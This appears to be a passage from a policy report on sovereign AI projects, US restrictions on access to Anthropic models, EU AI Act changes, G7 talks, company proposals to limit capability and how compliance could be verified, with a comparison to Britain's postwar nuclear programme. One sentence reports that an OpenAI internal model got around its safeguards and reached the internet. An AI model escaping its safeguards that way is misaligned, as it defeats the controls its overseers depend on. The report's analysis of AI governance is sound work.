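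Yet many of the plans predate the order. The EU published its sovereignty package on 3 June and Canada its national AI strategy on 4 June (Scott, 2026, *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*). Canada had also offered to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). France and Germany had announced their Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025. Nolan traces much of the distrust to American tariffs and the demand that Denmark surrender Greenland, neither of which concerned AI.

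Europe's larger plans came afterwards. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, where Ursula von der Leyen asked for at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty. According to Report.az's *Costa* (2026), that sum includes money for advanced AI models, chips and compute. Seven countries launched their joint laboratory on 2 December, and the Commission is preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to invest in European companies.

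The best evidence that restrictions led to spending comes from von der Leyen's speech in Paris in early December. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports her saying that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe must therefore invest where its dependence is riskiest. But she was justifying a policy she already favoured, and "advanced technologies" covers more than the two Anthropic models. The order probably made existing plans more urgent and easier to defend, but there is little sign that it produced a project nobody had wanted before.

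### How many sovereign projects train frontier models

In July Kerry wrote, without giving a source, that some 46 countries were funding about 135 sovereign AI projects. The number of projects is close to the count in the first release of an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ZDNet Korea's *UAE·일본 '소버린 AI' 투자 선두…한국은 7위* (2026) put that release's count at over 130 projects in April, and *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, on the blog consensusdrift, gives 139 in 56 jurisdictions. Neither article explains Kerry's figure of 46 countries.

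The count had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU by the end of June, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments started 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, and only the last 18 days of that half came after the order. The boom was therefore well under way before anyone lost access to Fable 5. If governments start well over 51 projects in the second half of 2026, that would be the first real evidence that the order added to the boom.

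The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) finds that only a handful of countries have backed their AI strategies with dedicated sovereign compute, while CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classes 59% of the projects it counts as infrastructure. CNAS's low thresholds help to explain the difference. Where the budget is public, an infrastructure project needs only $2 million of government money to be included, and a model or dataset needs only $250,000.

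About 63 of the projects concern models. Of these, 25 adapt a named published model, most often Meta's Llama, and another 21 train a model from scratch. CNAS finds that the models from all 21 lag far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger sovereign models, with 519 billion weights. It uses 33 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text), and its developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so the total is 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fiftieth of 10²⁶, which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave as the upper limit for training most of the Claude models released in 2026.

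Money is also short. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and outside the ten largest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. One frontier model costs roughly $2.6 billion to develop, according to the estimate given earlier.

Still, CNAS offers some support for the idea that fear of a cut-off leads governments to build their own models. The number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled each year, and CNAS attributes this to countries' worry that foreign providers may cut them off. That worry evidently existed before the June order, which confirmed it.

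### Whether the frontier becomes more crowded

The claim that national projects will increase competition at the frontier is still conjecture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that advanced model development is still concentrated in a few countries, even as more governments adopt sovereign AI strategies. A European programme on the scale of the €800 billion in the September strategy could change that, but no government has committed that much. The follower labs that Europe can afford would put little pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI, because Moonshot already trails them by about three months.

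Restrictions could also strengthen an existing rival. Chinese models were largely absent from sovereign projects before 2025, but CNAS now finds them in such projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan. If American restrictions sent more governments to Alibaba or Moonshot, Chinese developers would gain users and influence, and the race would become closer even without new entrants. But the six countries chose these models before the order could have had much effect, and nobody has yet published figures showing a shift since.

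Sovereignty spending may even slow the leaders slightly. CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast anyone can add AI compute. While supply is short, chips that go to the EU's planned gigafactories can't go to American laboratories. But over several years the extra orders would give chipmakers a reason to expand, so this effect may not last.

The main race, between the United States and China, does not depend on Europe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. President Trump said at the signing of the September accord that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

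A cycle in which restrictions spur a rival's effort, and that effort prompts more restrictions, is also most plausible between the United States and China. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that China was mobilising vast resources to catch up, and cited this as a reason to keep the American and allied lead as large as possible. In this case, a rival's effort led to calls for more restriction. No comparable evidence exists for Europe. The US government issued the June order because of a flaw in a model's safeguards, not because of European competition.

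### The case that restriction makes the race safer

Supporters of restriction can use the same theory as their critics. If more rivals usually mean more danger, a government should keep the number of rivals small. A leader far enough ahead can then pause to fix its models without losing first place.

Anthropic makes a version of this case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028. The company argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules that govern it, that they have a substantial lead in compute, and that they should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but that does not make the argument wrong.

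Events in the autumn give it some support. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on its successors during the first 14 days after training. Six weeks is nearly half of Anthropic's 93-day lead over the best open-weight model in early December. A company with a two-week lead would have found the same decision much harder.

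These pauses are also evidence against the last step of the feedback argument, since both companies slowed down while competing hard. But the delays were short, and OpenAI said its pause weakened its competitive position. The pauses show that rivals can still be somewhat cautious, but not how cautious they would be if there were twice as many companies at the frontier.

The argument for protecting a lead depends on the kind of restriction. Chip controls can slow a rival's training, but denying foreigners access to hosted models mostly affects users who were never going to build one, so the June order hardly delayed rivals. A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work, and a president who expects the race to have only one winner may prefer to extend the lead.

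### What has become of the EU AI Act

If fear of falling behind were already weakening Europe's safety rules, the effect would most likely appear in the AI Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's AI rules changed on 27 July. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys apply from 2 August 2028. The timetable is unchanged for duties on general-purpose models, which include transparency, reporting and, for the largest models, managing systemic risks. The European AI Office also gained stronger powers to inspect companies, demand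 information and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The delay therefore does not affect the part of the Act most directly relevant to an arms race. Postponing a rule on software that screens job applicants, for example, does not make it easier to train a frontier model carelessly.

Officials gave mostly practical reasons for the changes. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), they help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* lists missing technical standards, late appointments of national authorities and the cost of compliance. Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* notes that the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered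 the original deadline practically impossible to meet.

The other official reason, Europe's competitiveness, is closer to a race argument, but it reflects worry about European companies' costs rather than a willingness to accept more risk because a rival is ahead. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The June order can't have caused the changes, because the Commission had proposed them seven months earlier and Parliament voted only four days after the order.

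Arguments about an AI race have had a more visible effect in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how American politicians and companies have invoked an arms race since 2022 to resist regulation. In May 2026, according to Axios, Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced models because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer order in June, and Kerry reports that negotiations had cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30. This happened before Anthropic's models were withdrawn, so it is evidence that racing weakens safety rules, but not that access restrictions do.

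The former security minister Tom Tugendhat responded to the cut-off by criticising Britain's approach to regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. The feedback argument predicts this response, although a former minister's complaint is a long way from a change in the law.

The EU would face a harder test if one of its own projects approached the frontier. The Commission would then have to enforce the duties on systemic risk against a laboratory that member states had paid for and that leaders had promised would compete with OpenAI. It has not yet had to choose between enforcing those duties and supporting such a laboratory.

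### Joint testing and the G7

Cooperation on testing continued after the order. A few weeks later, the British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 together. This was comparatively easy because the model was Chinese and both institutes could download it. With American models, AISI depends on what the developers provide.

The G7 leaders met in Évian from 15 to 17 June, three days after the order. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. At lunch, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

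The joint statement apparently set no limit on what developers may build. The G7 had not been close to agreeing on one before the order, so the order cannot fairly be blamed for that. But governments that had just lost access understandably wanted it back, and they had only one working lunch with the companies. President Macron accepted that advanced models carried security risks and called regulation imperative, but warned that an excessively nationalist approach could damage cooperation, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*.

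Another argument for a European frontier model is that it would earn Europe a seat in negotiations, where Europe would press for limits. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that sovereignty mattered partly because nobody should want a world with "two hegemons". The EU has more experience than anyone else in regulating general-purpose models, and Dublin's agenda included cooperation on governance. In December, however, Macron said of the race with the United States and China that "we want to win this race". Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, had told the leaders in Dublin that Europe could take the lead in it. A frontier model would give Europe more influence, but it would also give Europe a national champion to protect, and European leaders might use the influence for that.

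### Limits on capability, and who could check them

The most specific proposals for limits in 2026 came from companies. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain thresholds until people can better understand and monitor AI's behaviour. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

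Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would agree limits on how far AI may surpass human ability, and raise them as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Common standards would also keep companies that take longer over safety from losing ground to those that don't, in an attempt to prevent the last step of the feedback argument.

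OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's Pachocki concedes. It adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code, and that the proposal doesn't specify a verifier, a penalty or a clear role for governments.

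Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a different plan on the same day. He wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties test models and can block their training or release. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

Whether a country without access to the models could help enforce such limits depends on what is limited.

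| Limit on | What a verifier has to see | Could a state without access check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Partly, if it hosts data centres or supplies chip-making equipment |
| Perplexity | The model's predictions on texts its developer has not seen | No |
| How well people can monitor the model | Its reasoning and behaviour in tests | No |
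| Use of a new model to build the next | Records and staff inside the laboratory | No |

Excluded states could play their largest role in an agreement that limits computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training and verify the caps by tracking AI chips. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan know a great deal about where chips and chipmaking machines are sent, and countries that host data centres can send inspectors to them. The weakness is that better training methods let developers do more with the same computing power, so the caps would have to fall over time.

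For the other limits, a verifier needs access to the models, including ones that no customer can use yet. The think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification, and that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Access restrictions that keep out allied testers would make such coordination harder.

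Excluded states would give up little at first by signing, because a common ceiling binds the leaders and leaves everyone below it free to catch up. A French or Korean government might well prefer that to an unlimited race it was losing. But it would be relying on American companies' own measurements, under an agreement that gave it no role, and it could still lose access the next day. It would have good reason to ask for guaranteed access or a place among the inspectors in return for signing, but neither company proposal offers it such a place.

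### Britain and France after 1946

The United States has shut allies out of a powerful technology before. British scientists worked on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952.

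The dates make that sequence weaker support for the feedback argument than it seems. British ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the Act. France founded its atomic energy commission in October 1945 and made its decisive moves towards a bomb in the 1950s, after defeat in Indochina and humiliation at Suez. It tested its first bomb in February 1960. The American ban made both programmes slower and more expensive and strengthened the case for independence, but the wish for a national bomb already existed. Canada, which had also taken part in the wartime work, fell under the same ban but never built nuclear weapons.

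Exclusion does seem to have encouraged haste in Britain. The government wanted a hydrogen bomb quickly, partly to win back American cooperation and partly because a test ban seemed likely. To produce more material for it, managers at Windscale reduced the metal cladding on cartridges in their reactors. In October 1957 one reactor caught fire and spread radioactive iodine across the country. The designers' poor understanding of how the reactor's graphite stored energy was also a cause.

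In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed Washington, Congress changed the law to let the United States help allies design nuclear weapons if they had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Britain qualified and France did not. An ally could reasonably have concluded that it had to build its own weapon first to get American help. If Washington treated AI in the same way, it would offer Europe access to American frontier models once Europe had built one of its own and needed them less.

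Once it had the bomb, Britain helped negotiate the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France, which also had the bomb, refused to sign, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Having the technology gave Britain a place in the negotiations, which it used to support limits, but France's example shows that Europe might not do the same with AI. Neither country did much to change the pace of the main arms race, between the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain and France each peaked at roughly 500 warheads, while the United States had more than 30,000 in the 1960s.

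The comparison with Britain's nuclear programme fails in several ways. Britain lost American help for twelve years, whereas Europeans lost Fable 5 for 18 days and can buy its successors today. A bomb from 1952 could still destroy a city in 1962, so Britain had to catch up only once for each type of weapon, while a European AI laboratory would have to keep catching up. Britain could also make its own plutonium, but Europe would buy American chips.

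Agreements to limit AI would also be harder to police than the 1963 treaty. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, without the tester's permission, but no instrument outside a data centre can detect when a model being trained there passes an agreed limit.
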